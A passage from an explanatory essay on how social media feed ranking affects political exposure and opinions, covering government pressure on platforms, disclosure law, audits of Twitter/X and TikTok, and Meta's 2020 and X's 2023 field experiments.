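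*Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) was the main attempt to stop this in court. Two Republican-led states and five social media users sued the Biden administration, which they said had pushed platforms to suppress posts about COVID-19 and elections. The Supreme Court rejected the case 6–3 without deciding whether the pressure was lawful. It held that the plaintiffs couldn't trace the restrictions on their posts to the government, because the platforms had their own reasons to moderate and had started before the officials intervened.

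Even so, the evidence of pressure was considerable. In March 2021 Facebook emailed the White House that it was reducing the spread of posts that discouraged vaccination, even those with no false claim it could act on. In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg wrote to the House Judiciary Committee that senior Biden administration officials had pressed his company for months to censor COVID-19 content, including jokes, though he accepted that the decisions had been the company's own.

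Republicans have done it too. The Volokh Conspiracy, another law blog, reported that in 2018 Trump complained that 96% of Google's results for "Trump News" came from left-wing media and promised that the situation "will be addressed". Asked about regulating Google, his economic adviser Larry Kudlow said, "We're taking a look at it." During Trump's second administration, the State Department announced that it would deny visas to people who had worked in content moderation or fact-checking, and a federal court ruled against it in July 2026, according to Masnick (2026) on the website Techdirt.

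Civil-liberties groups therefore have to defend companies' right to moderate while criticising how they use it. On 17 October 2026, during a national push for early voting, Meta shut the main Instagram account of No Kings, a protest movement against Trump. The posts came back after about ninety minutes, but organisers were still locked out hours into the day, according to Keck (2026) in *When Musk and Zuck scream "free speech," we don't have to listen*. Meta blamed mistakes and denied interfering on purpose. *Social Media When Elections Are Close* (McSherry, 2026) gives the position of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, that perfect moderation at this scale is impossible but powerful platforms still have to get reasonably close, above all when people need good information to vote.

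Keck is less sympathetic to the companies and argues that in most of the world free speech doesn't include a licence to interfere with elections. The case also weakens the contrast between companies and the state. In *Why Social Media Platforms Should Adopt a 'Militant Democracy' Framework* (Hendrix, 2026), two researchers discuss what a platform's staff can do when its owner's interests have merged with those of an autocratic leader. If an owner tilts a feed to please a president, a rule that keeps the state out of rankings protects the kind of political influence it was meant to prevent.

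### Whether free speech covers silence about ranking

Editors usually put their own name or their newspaper's on what they publish. A platform that claims an editor's rights while telling users that the feed simply reflects their interests is in a weaker moral position, but this does little to weaken its position in American law. Volokh and Falk argue that a company has no duty to meet its users' expectations of neutrality. They cite a court that refused to hold a technology adviser liable for a supposedly biased ranking even though the firm had advertised its objectivity.

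Outright lies are legally riskier for platforms. A South Carolina judge let the state's case against TikTok go ahead partly because the First Amendment doesn't protect knowing misrepresentations in commerce. On that reasoning, a platform that promised never to favour a candidate and then did so might be liable, while one that promised nothing would be safe. Current law therefore gives companies a reason to say as little as possible about how they rank.

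A legislature could change that by requiring disclosure, as the European Union does. American courts ask whether such a duty unduly burdens speech, a test from a 1985 case about lawyers' advertisements. The Florida and Texas laws also made platforms explain to users why they had removed or altered a post, and two appeals courts disagreed about whether this was too burdensome. The Eleventh Circuit thought it was, because platforms would have to explain millions of decisions a day and might be discouraged from moderating at all. The Fifth Circuit thought platforms could expand the appeals process they already had. The Supreme Court left the question to the lower courts, but told them to consider that moderating a main feed is expression.

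Disclosing a general ranking rule looks much less burdensome than explaining individual decisions. A platform that halves the scores of political posts could say so in one sentence. X publishes far more than that about its ranking, although gaps in the published code show that voluntary disclosure can leave out what matters.

A more serious worry is that disclosure could give officials another way to pressure platforms. If a platform disclosed that it demotes false claims of election fraud, the Texas attorney general would know whom to investigate, and the platform might drop the rule to avoid trouble.

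But secrecy about ranking also protects officials. The plaintiffs in *Murthy* lost because they couldn't show which demotions came from the government and which from the companies. A dated public record of ranking changes, listing any official requests beside them, would have given them evidence for tracing those demotions. People who fear the state more than the companies therefore have reason to want such a record, as long as the law only requires companies to disclose their rules and leaves them free to choose those rules.

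## Does ranking change which political news people see?

A public record of changes to a company's ranking formula would not show how those changes affected people's feeds. To measure that, researchers record what people see and compare it with a baseline. These comparisons consistently show that ranking changes the mix of political posts. It is harder to say which side gains, partly because the answer depends on the baseline researchers choose.

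### Four baselines

Suppose 60 of the 100 political posts in a woman's algorithmic feed lean right. The table compares her feed with four baselines, using invented numbers.

| Baseline | Right-leaning posts per 100 | Verdict on her feed |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed: the newest posts from accounts she follows | 55 | Ranking favours the right by 5 |
| Followed accounts: everything those accounts posted that week | 60 | Ranking favours neither side |
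| All posts available: every political post on the platform | 70 | Ranking favours the left by 10 |
| Equal split between the parties | 50 | Ranking favours the right by 10 |

Researchers usually compare a ranked feed with a chronological one because the chronological feed shows what a user would see if the company switched ranking off. But a chronological feed gives more space to accounts that post a lot. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* reports an audit of Twitter in which news outlets lost more visibility from ranking than any other accounts, probably because they post more often than ordinary people. We could say that Twitter suppressed the news, or that chronological order had given it too much room.

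A baseline of everything posted by the accounts she follows doesn't depend on when she opens the app. This matters in the example because her left-leaning accounts post mostly in the evening, when she happens to be online. Neither baseline is much help with posts from strangers, which now make up most of the feed on some platforms. According to *The Missing Link*, only 7% of what people see on Instagram and 17% on Facebook comes from friends or accounts they follow.

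Counting all available posts would include those from strangers, but only the company has a full count. An equal split between parties is easy to calculate and suits a televised debate, but it is a harsh test of ranking because a system that treated every post alike would fail whenever one party's supporters posted more.

Elon Musk's account shows how much the choice of baseline matters. In the audit that found news outlets losing out, Twitter's ranking amplified him more than anyone else, compared with chronological feeds. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) used sock puppet accounts on X during the 2024 American campaign and compared partisan accounts' feeds with those of politically balanced accounts. By that measure, Musk was among the most demoted people in left-leaning feeds. Left-leaning accounts may still have seen a great deal of him, only less than the balanced accounts did.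 If X had pushed his posts equally into every feed, this comparison would have missed it, just as Robertson's comparison of partisans would have missed a lean in the results that all Google users saw.

### Twitter's study of its own feed

The largest comparison of ranked and chronological feeds was done inside Twitter. When the company introduced ranking in 2016, it left a random 1% of its users on the old chronological feed. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022) compared this group, which included nearly two million daily users, with a sample of users with the ranked feed. All six researchers worked for Twitter or had consulted for it.

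"Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter" tracked 3,634 accounts belonging to national legislators in seven countries from April to August 2020. For each party, it compared the share of users who saw at least one of the party's tweets on the ranked feed with the share who did on the chronological feed. Amplification of 0% means the two shares were equal, and 100% means the share was twice as large on the ranked feed.

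All the parties gained from ranking, and some more than tripled their reach. The main party of the right gained more than the main party of the left in Canada, Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Spain. In the seventh country, Germany, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The gap was widest in Canada, where the Conservatives gained 167% and the Liberals 43%, and in Britain, where the Conservatives gained 176% and Labour 112%.

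When the researchers looked at politicians one at a time, however, they found no link between party and amplification. The parties can still differ as groups, because a party's total audience depends on how much its politicians' audiences overlap. Suppose each party has two politicians, and on the chronological feed both reach the same 100 people. Ranking doubles every politician's audience to 200. The left's two politicians both reach the same 200 people, so their party reaches 200. The right's two politicians each gain a different 100 people, so their party reaches 300. Amplification is 100% for each of the four politicians, but it is 100% for the left's party and 200% for the right's.

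Contrary to popular theories, parties of the far left and far right generally gained less from ranking than moderate parties in the same country. Ranking didn't consistently favor either governments or oppositions. Among American news outlets, the most right-wing gained slightly more than the most left-wing, but the size of the gap depended on which of two published media bias ratings the researchers used.

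Twitter could see every tweet and every user's feed, but it didn't find out why the right gained more. In its announcement, the company said the pattern was much harder to explain than to detect because it arose from the interaction of people and software. Twitter said it would be a problem if the system's design gave one side preferential treatment, but not necessarily if people simply reacted more to one side's tweets. Huszár and colleagues suggested that parties might use Twitter differently, but didn't pursue the question further.

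These numbers probably understate the effect of ranking. People on the chronological feed still saw tweets that users of the ranked feed had retweeted, which made the two groups more alike. The numbers also predate changes to the company's owner and its ranking formula.

Later research on X found a similar pattern. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 field experiment that compared the platform's algorithmic and chronological feeds. According to a summary by QUT, an Australian university, the algorithmic feed contained 2.9 percentage points more right-leaning content than the chronological one. It also contained fewer posts from traditional media.

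Ranking can also be measured against a baseline of the accounts each user follows. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) grouped volunteers by political leaning and checked which of the accounts they followed Twitter favoured. For far-left volunteers, ranking raised the visibility of far-left accounts by about 22%, and the advantage shrank as the accounts' politics moved further from the volunteers' own. This is compatible with Twitter's own result, because a ranking system can show each user more of what they already agree with and also give one party more reach overall.

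Ranking also changes the tone of the politics people see. In the audit that found news outlets losing reach, ranked tweets were more partisan than chronological ones and more hostile to the other side, each by 0.24 standard deviations, a unit based on how much tweets usually differ from one another. Among political tweets, the ranked ones expressed more anger by 0.75 standard deviations. If anger follows a bell curve, the average ranked political tweet was angrier than about three quarters of the chronological ones.

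### TikTok in the 2024 campaign

More than half of Americans under 34 use TikTok (Ge, Gautam and colleagues, 2026, *Exposure to news and political content on TikTok*). Almost everything in its main feed, For You, is recommended, so followed accounts are little use as a baseline for measuring the effect of ranking. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) mostly compared Republican and Democratic sock puppet accounts with each other in *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, published in *Nature*.

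For 27 weeks from 30 April 2024, researchers created 21 new TikTok accounts a week, each on its own phone, with an invented name and an age between 22 and 24. Software made the phones appear to be in New York, Texas or Georgia. In each state, three accounts spent a day watching up to 400 videos from Democratic channels, and three did the same with Republican channels. Three more accounts, in Georgia, skipped this step to imitate people without a particular interest in politics. For the next six days, every account watched ten videos an hour from its For You feed. TikTok detected some of the accounts as bots and others lost their internet connection, so only 323 of the 567 audits were usable. These produced more than 280,000 recommendations.

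The Republican accounts received about 11.5% more videos that favoured their own side than the Democratic accounts did. The Democratic accounts saw about 7.5% more material from the other side, most of it attacks on Democrats. *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025), an earlier version of the study, found that 27% of Donald Trump's videos shown to partisan accounts went to Democratic ones, while 15% of Kamala Harris's went to Republican ones. On foreign policy, Democratic accounts saw more Republican-leaning videos than Democratic-leaning ones. Republican accounts saw the most opposing videos on abortion, but only a quarter of the videos they saw on that topic leaned Democratic.

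The obvious objection is that Republican videos were more popular or that there were more of them. In the sample, Republican channels did outnumber Democratic ones, by 75 to 56, and the largest ones had more followers. The researchers handled this in several ways:

- They paired the channels the accounts watched at the start, so that each Democratic channel had a Republican counterpart with similar numbers of followers and likes.
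- They compared the same number of recommendations for each pair of accounts. The Republican accounts had watched fewer videos at the start, which should have weakened the pull towards their own side.
- They simulated 48 feeds that chose videos by likes, shares, comments, followers and similar measures, some with a preference for recent videos. None of the 48 leaned as far to the right as the real feed, and most leaned towards the Democrats.
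- They read the comments to check whether Democrats were seeking out Republican videos to argue with. They found no sign of it.

The study was carefully designed, and chance is a poor explanation for a skew that appeared in all three states. The labels are somewhat uncertain. Only 23% of the videos had transcripts, which three language models sorted by party. The models' labels matched human judgments of political stance for 96% of a test sample, but they were based on the text alone, without the pictures or music. The simulated feeds could also include only videos the researchers had collected, because nobody outside TikTok has a full list of the available videos.

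The audit's bots watched each recommended video for up to ten seconds, whatever its content. A real Democrat might have swiped past an attack on Harris at once, which would have led TikTok to recommend fewer such videos. The audit measured what TikTok recommends to someone who signals their politics for a day and then responds to every video in the same way. In a survey of 1,000 American TikTok users, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to report seeing more content from their own side. This fits the audit, although people's memories of their feeds are weak evidence.

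None of this shows that anyone at TikTok wanted the skew. The system may rely on signals that outsiders can't see, such as how long people keep watching. Ibrahim and colleagues calculated that a hidden signal would have to favour Republican videos 9.4 times as strongly as likes, comments, views and shares do together, and they think such a signal is unlikely to exist. That seems too confident, because viewing time doesn't have to rise and fall with likes, and people may watch an attack to the end without liking it. A formula that rewarded long viewing would then favour whichever side made more gripping attacks, and an instruction to favour Republicans could produce the same recordings.

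After 11 November 2024, TikTok got better at detecting bots, and the researchers had to stop. The new American owners have since announced that they would retrain the ranking system, so outsiders would need a new test to find out whether the skew remains, and the improved bot detection makes that test harder to run.

### Angry replies on X

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) provides the most recent evidence on X, comparing users' feeds with what they say they care about. (This is Ziv Epstein, not the Robert Epstein of the search experiments.) The study recruited 715 American users in September and October 2024. They answered a standard questionnaire on 19 values, such as tradition, caring for others and personal security, and installed a browser extension that recorded both their ranked For You feed and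 a feed containing only posts from accounts they followed. A language model labelled the values that each post expressed.

For each person, the researchers then ordered the 19 values in three lists: by how much the person cared about them, by how often they appeared in posts from accounts the person followed, and by how much X's ranking amplified them. They compared the lists using a correlation that equals 1 when two lists are in the same order, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

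| Compared with people's stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that X's ranking amplified | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

The accounts people followed matched their values fairly well, with a correlation of 0.30 and no difference between the parties. X's ranking tended to pick the posts from these accounts that matched their values least. This mismatch was moderate for Democrats and close to zero for Republicans, and when the study was repeated, the ranking slightly favored posts that matched Republicans' values. X amplified posts about tradition, obeying rules and the security of society, and demoted posts about caring for others and protecting nature.

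Replies may explain why, because people mostly like and repost what they agree with but often reply to argue. The ranking formula in the code Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like.

Suppose a Democrat's feed could show her a friend's post about a local clinic or a stranger's taunt about liberals. The ranking model predicts a 5% chance that she will like the friend's post and a 0.2% chance that she will reply to it. For the taunt, it predicts a 0.2% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply. If a reply counted the same as a like, the friend's post would score higher, 0.052 to 0.012. If a reply counts 27 times as much, the taunt scores higher, 0.272 to 0.104. She replies angrily, but the system has no way of recording that she hated the taunt. After she replies to a few more like it, the model predicts a 2% chance of a reply, which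 raises the next taunt's score to 0.542.

Epstein and colleagues suspect that Democrats are more prone to this loop because most popular posts on X express Republican values, which gives Democrats more to argue with. They note that no experiment has tested this. The evidence on replies is also thin. The researchers had values for 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and only about 65 of these (6.8%) were replies. They had much more data for their finding that the feed doesn't match people's values than for this explanation.

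The study also measured values, not politics, so it doesn't show how many more Republican posts Democrats saw. A mismatch isn't obviously bad, either. A feed that perfectly reflected its user's values would be the echo chamber that Habermas feared, and Ziv Epstein himself called that prospect "very scary and dark" in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). The strongest complaint is that users didn't choose the mismatch. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes an experiment in which people set up feeds according to the values they wanted to see. The order of posts in those feeds was unrelated to the order in their ordinary engagement feeds.

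X didn't answer 404 Media's questions, but its former head of product, Nikita Bier, responded in a post on 18 August. He agreed that the prediction of replies had been the main source of "ragebait" but said this was "no longer true". He wrote that in July X had boosted the reply prediction 15-fold for posts from friends, and that this had cut ragebait by about 90%.

In the example, the boost would lift the clinic post from 0.104 to 0.86, well above the taunt at 0.542. The boost raises friends' posts without lowering the taunt's score, so a user whose friends rarely post might notice little difference. Bier gave no data, and in Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, the reporter wrote that their own feed suggested otherwise. Bier may still be right, because the researchers collected the feeds almost two years before they published,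 and X has changed its weights many times since. But only X has the records that could confirm a 90% reduction.

### What ranking teaches the people who post

Ranking affects what gets posted as well as which posts people see, because politicians, publishers and activists can see how many people each of their posts reaches and adjust accordingly. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that ranking therefore works as a selection environment. People who post learn which messages do well, and over time the supply changes for everyone, including people who never use a ranked feed.

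Facebook's 2018 change to its feed is the best-known example. The new formula rewarded comments and reshares, and political parties in Europe complained to the company about its effects. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021, from documents that Frances Haugen leaked, that one Polish party had told Facebook's researchers the new ranking had made its posts more negative. The party's social media team estimated that the negative share had risen from half to 80%. The newspaper also reported that Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, had told Facebook that the formula was rewarding his company's most divisive articles and pressuring his staff to produce more of them.

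Facebook's staff recorded the party's complaint, so the company knew about the problem. The complaint is weaker evidence of cause and effect, because the figures are the party's own estimate and a party that has started attacking its opponents has an obvious reason to blame somebody else. Still, politicians rarely volunteer that they have become nastier, and their account fits what the formula rewarded.

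Politicians can draw a similar lesson from TikTok. *Toxic politics and TikTok engagement in the 2024 U.S. election* (2025), an analysis of 51,680 political videos, found that toxic and partisan videos drew more engagement, and that videos about immigration and election fraud drew a lot of toxicity and attention. In the sock-puppet audits, 71% of the labelled videos that took a side attacked a party instead of supporting one. These findings show that attacks were common and rewarded with engagement, but not that anybody learned to make them because of ranking, since negative campaigning is much older than TikTok.

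If Clementson is right, this kind of learning also makes the baselines unreliable. Suppose that 20 of every 100 posts by politicians are attacks, and that ranking raises the number in people's feeds to 30, which is amplification of 50%. The politicians notice and post more attacks. A few years later, 50 of every 100 posts are attacks and the feed shows 60. Measured against a chronological feed, amplification has fallen to 20%, so an auditor would report that the ranking had become milder, even though users see twice as many attacks as before.

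Field experiments can't detect this learning either, since it affects both groups. Researchers would have to follow the same politicians across a known change in the ranking formula and check whether their posts changed on that platform but not on others.

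## Does changing the feed change what people believe?

The two best-known field experiments on whether ranking changes people's opinions appear to contradict each other. On Facebook and Instagram in 2020, removing ranking for three months had no detectable effect on political attitudes, but on X in 2023, seven weeks with ranking moved people's opinions to the right.

### Meta's experiments in 2020

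Before the 2020 presidential election, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, agreed to run experiments with outside academics. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *First Findings from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Election Study Released*, Meta could refuse a design only on legal, privacy or practical grounds and could not censor the findings. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, reports that Michael Wagner, a University of Wisconsin professor who monitored the collaboration, called the studies rigorous but thought Meta had shaped the agenda enough to limit the researchers' independence.

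Meta placed invitations at the top of people's feeds, asking them to answer surveys and share records of their activity on the platform. On Facebook, 14.6 million people saw an invitation and 1.3% agreed. Between 24 September and 23 December, random groups of these volunteers saw altered feeds while the rest kept their usual ranked ones.

One group got a chronological feed, which changed what they saw. Out of every 1,000 posts on Facebook, the number from untrustworthy sources rose from 26 to about 44 and the number about politics rose from 135 to about 156, while the number of uncivil posts fell from 32 to about 18. This group also spent about a fifth less time on the platform than those who kept the ranked feed. The volunteers were already heavy users, so even the chronological group spent 37% more time there than the average American user, compared with 73% more for the ranked group.

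Their political attitudes did not change measurably. The researchers were most interested in affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the opposing one. They used questions like the one in Cunningham (2023), which asks how warm a person feels about Republicans on a scale from 0 to 100. The chronological feed had no significant effect on this gap, on how far apart the two sides stood on policy, on political knowledge or on turnout.

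Another group saw no reshared posts, which are posts passed on from someone else. Content from untrustworthy sources fell by 30.6%, though it made up only 2.6% of the average feed. Political news fell by more than half. Attitudes again stayed the same, but these people knew less about recent news than those who still saw reshares. *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023) describes this loss of knowledge as clear among the volunteers but uncertain for Facebook users in general. The loss makes sense because the change removed a little unreliable content and a great deal of ordinary news. A company could announce the same change as a measure against misinformation and leave its users less informed.

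In a third experiment the researchers cut what people saw from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups by about a third. Such sources supplied 50.4% of the median user's feed, compared with 14.7% from the other side. Most of the replacement content came from sources with no clear leaning. The researchers found no effect on affective polarization, opinions of the candidates or belief in false claims.

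Andrew Guess, a political scientist who led two of these studies, told Princeton SPIA (2023), his university's school of public affairs, that ranking strongly shapes people's experience on the platforms but that he saw limited evidence that it affects their attitudes. The political scientist Kevin Munger went further and hoped the results would end what he regards as the wrong criticisms of "the algorithm", which in his view blamed ranking for harms it reduced. The ranked feed had shown people less politics and far less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed did, and people had spent more time on it.

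The researchers suggested reasons for the lack of an effect that have little to do with ranking. Politics makes up a small part of what people see on Facebook, and Facebook is only one of their sources of information. Three months may also be too short for an effect to appear. And, as in Twitter's own study, people with a chronological feed still saw posts that users of the ranked feed had shared.

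### The 63 emergency changes

Facebook's ranking was not working normally during the study, although Munger's argument assumes it was. Around the election, Meta made 63 temporary changes, known as "break glass" measures, to slow the spread of inflammatory posts and false claims of voter fraud. These changes also affected the control group, whose feeds the researchers had left alone.

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, estimated the effects of the emergency changes using a separate set of Meta's data on views of news articles. They found that untrustworthy outlets' share of those views fell by around 24% after election day, 3 November. In the experiment, 26 of every 1,000 posts in the ranked feed were untrustworthy, 40.9% fewer than the 44 per 1,000 in the chronological feed. Bagchi and colleagues think the emergency changes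 may explain a considerable part of this gap.

As a rough estimate, if the changes cut untrustworthy content by 24%, an ordinary ranked feed would have held about 34 such posts per 1,000 instead of 26 (26 ÷ 0.76 ≈ 34). The chronological feed, with 44, would then have held about 28% more than the ranked feed, not 69% more. This probably overstates the correction, because the drop began almost six weeks into a thirteen-week experiment. Bagchi and colleagues also define untrustworthy content differently from the original study, and they warn that a surge of election rumours could have affected their estimate. On these figures, Facebook's ranking would still have reduced untrustworthy content in normal times, but by much less than the published result implies.

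The changes could also have hidden an effect on attitudes. The emergency changes made the ranked feed milder. If Facebook's ordinary ranking makes people more hostile to the other party, the volunteers who kept the ranked feed would have been less hostile than usual. Their attitudes would then have been similar to those of the chronological group, and the researchers would have found no effect even though the ordinary ranking has one.

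How likely this is depends on what the changes did and how long they lasted, which Meta has not published. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes twelve of the 63 changes, using a leaked memo that Jackson helped write for the congressional committee on the January 6 attack. One reduced a post's reach in proportion to how confident Facebook's software was that it contained hate speech or incitement, so 60% confidence meant a 60% cut. Another demoted posts containing words associated with claims of voter fraud. Meta ended the first in early December and the second on 30 November, then brought both back after the attack on the Capitol. The ranked feed therefore changed several times during the experiment.

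A later paper from the same collaboration also suggests that the period was abnormal. According to Iyer, it found that views of the most widely shared misinformation on Facebook fell almost to zero in the two weeks before the election, around the time Meta was introducing the measures.

Jackson writes that Guess and his colleagues stand by their results and point out that they had warned against reading them too simply. They did write in their paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results. But according to the later *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, none of the original publications explicitly mentioned the emergency measures. The general warning was accurate, but readers could not have learned from it that the ranking in the study was temporary. The random assignment is still sound, and the experiment remains a fair comparison between a chronological feed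 and the feed Facebook ran that autumn.

### Quitting the platform

The same project paid 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users to stay off the platforms altogether. A random 27% received $150 for staying off for the six weeks before the election, and the others received $25 for staying off for one week.

Quitting Facebook removes friends, groups and advertisements along with the ranking, so it can't isolate what ranking does, but it does help to judge how large an effect to expect. If six weeks without Facebook hardly changes a person's politics, reordering her posts for six weeks is unlikely to have a much larger effect, unless the feed contains opposing influences and losing them all at once changes little overall.

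People who quit Facebook knew less about recent news, by 0.098 standard deviations (s.d.). They were slightly better at telling true claims from the false ones then in circulation, and their affective polarization fell by 0.031 s.d., but neither of these two changes was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they tested.

Quitting had no detectable effect on turnout, but the experiment could only rule out effects larger than about 1.6 percentage points. Facebook's voting reminders raised turnout by much less than that, so the experiment would have missed an effect of the size Zittrain worries about. Gauthier and colleagues note that people who quit in 2020 reported fewer net votes for Trump, though this result did not meet the threshold the researchers had set in advance. A 2018 experiment found that quitting Facebook reduced political polarization.

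### Switching X's ranking on

All three of Meta's feed experiments changed Facebook's ranking for people who were already used to it, so none tested what happens when ranking begins. That test became possible on X in 2023. Users could choose between an algorithmic feed, called For You, and a chronological one, called Following, so researchers could assign people to either without the company's help.

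Gauthier and colleagues used the polling firm YouGov to recruit Americans who used X at least several times a month. At the start, 76% of them used the algorithmic feed, which is X's default, and 24% had chosen the chronological one. The researchers then randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it. On average they stayed for seven weeks between July and September, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. Among those whose settings the researchers could check, 89% were on their assigned feed.

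This amounts to two experiments, one on people who had been using the chronological feed and one on people who had been using the algorithmic feed. The table shows how the four groups differed at the end.

| | Chronological throughout | Switched to algorithmic | Algorithmic throughout | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Called the investigations into Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
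| Average score for sharing Republican priorities (0 to 100) | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Took an unfavourable view of Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed at least one conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

People who switched to the algorithmic feed became more conservative on every one of these questions than people who kept the chronological feed. On the criminal investigations into Trump, the difference was about 56 people in every 1,000. Each group had around 600 members, so that is about 34 people, and the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 102 in 1,000. People who switched from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one barely differed from those who stayed.

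In the second row, each participant has a score of 0, 33, 67 or 100 for how much they prioritized issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. The average rose by 4.7 points. In a group of 1,000, that would happen if 47 people went from the lowest score to the highest, or if 141 people each moved up one step and everyone else's score stayed the same. The second change is far milder, but the average doesn't show which occurred, so the rise does not mean that 4.7% of users changed sides.

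Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions on policy and current news into one index to guard against chance results. Switching to the algorithmic feed moved the index to the right by 0.12 s.d., with a plausible range from 0.04 to 0.21. If opinions follow a bell curve, that shift takes someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. The switch did not affect party identification or affective polarization.

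People who had recently switched to the algorithmic feed gave nearly the same answers as people who had used it all along. On Zelensky, the two groups were 0.1 points apart. This suggests that the effect comes quickly and then levels off, because long-standing users should have been well to the right of newcomers if ranking kept pushing people further each month. The comparison is not conclusive, since the groups had chosen different feeds before the study and may have differed in other ways.

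The shift seems to have come mostly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed, though the sample was too small to be sure. Conservative posts made up 5.4% of the political posts in Democrats' chronological feeds and 9.3% in their algorithmic ones, compared with 52.4% and 54.2% for Republicans and independents. Democrats' views therefore changed less even though their feeds changed more. This fits the argument that people's loyalties limit how much a feed can change their views, since ranking seems to have moved mainly people who already leaned conservative.

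### Accounts that people went on following

The mix of accounts in a feed may matter as much as its overall lean. A browser extension saved the first 100 posts that some participants would see in X's chronological and algorithmic feeds. News outlets supplied 26.7% of posts in the chronological feed and 11.3% in the algorithmic one. The share from political activists rose from 21.5% to 27.3%, and the share from entertainment accounts rose from 42.4% to 51.6%. The average post in the algorithmic feed had 13,212 likes, nearly five times as many as in the chronological feed. X's ranking thus replaced some news posts with posts from activists and entertainers, and that alone could change which issues seemed important.

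Switching ranking on changed opinions, but switching it off did not change them back. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because ranking changes which accounts people follow. A user who sees a conservative activist in the For You feed may follow him and keep seeing his posts after returning to the chronological feed.

To test this, the researchers checked what people's chronological feeds would have contained at the end of the study. Among people who had used the chronological feed before, those who spent the seven weeks on the algorithmic feed had 60% more posts by conservative accounts in their chronological feeds, or about 24 posts in every 100 instead of 15. There was no comparable change among people whose ranking the researchers had switched off, since they still followed the same accounts.

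There is some independent evidence that following different accounts changes opinions. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) reports a field experiment from the 2024 campaign, in which researchers offered young American adults rewards for quizzes to get them to follow five video creators each. Those who followed progressive-minded creators became more engaged with politics and moved to the left on policy. But people expecting a quiz probably watch more closely than ordinary viewers, so the effect may be smaller in everyday use.

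The evidence for the mechanism on X is weaker than the evidence for the change in opinions. Only some participants let the researchers see whom they followed, and only 556 of these had started on the chronological feed. The rise from 8.0% to 11.7% in the table therefore amounts to about ten people. The 60% figure is based on recordings from even fewer participants.

The experiment also never switched ranking on and then off again for the same person. Some people had used the algorithmic feed before the study, and their opinions did not change when they left it. Gauthier and colleagues infer from this that the effect lasts. They admit that people who deliberately choose a chronological feed may be different, which could also explain the result. These users were slightly older, better educated and more interested in news, but adjusting for these differences did not change the results. However,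 the researchers did not measure traits such as a wish for control, which might make someone both avoid ranking and react strongly to it.

Experts commenting in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) mostly praised the study's design. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, thought the study complements Meta's instead of contradicting it. He argued that X's ranking promotes whatever engages people, which in the United States in 2023 happened to be more conservative, so the same formula could favour a different side in another country. If he is right, the result shows that ranking can move opinions, but not that X meant it to. The experiment ran after Elon Musk bought the company but about a year before he endorsed Trump.

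### Moving hostile posts up or down

Switching between two feeds changes many things at once, and any of them could be responsible for an effect. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed only one of them in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024), which *Science* published in 2025. The study covered 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X on a computer during the summer of 2024. Participants installed a browser extension that reordered their For You feed before it appeared.

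A language model checked each political post for eight warning signs, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to working across party lines. Posts with at least four of these counted as hostile, and they made up about a tenth of what people normally saw. After three days without any change, the extension moved all the hostile posts far down some people's feeds. A separate experiment added hostile posts that agreed with the participant's own side. Each change lasted a week, and each had its own control group whose feeds were not reordered.

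People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale of 0 to 100, while people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers estimated that each effect equaled roughly three years of the usual growth in American affective polarization. Democrats and Republicans responded in similar ways. In answers to short questions inside the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts also reported being about five points less angry, and those who saw more reported being about five points angrier. These changes in anger had faded by the survey the day after the study ended.

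The two effects were the same size even though the extension cut hostile posts by 91% in one experiment and raised them by only 23% in the other. If feelings changed in proportion to the number of posts, the cut should have had about four times the effect of the increase. One possible reason it didn't is that the added posts all attacked the other party, while the removed ones came from both sides. Chance is another, because the plausible range for each effect runs from almost nothing to more than four degrees. *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes* (Beckwith), from the journal's publisher, adds that nobody knows whether the effects last.

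All the participants had agreed to the study and knew that it might alter their feed, but 74.2% noticed no effect of the extension on their experience of X, and others guessed at changes the researchers had not made. The 74.2% includes the control groups, whose feeds had not changed, so it doesn't measure how many people missed a real change.

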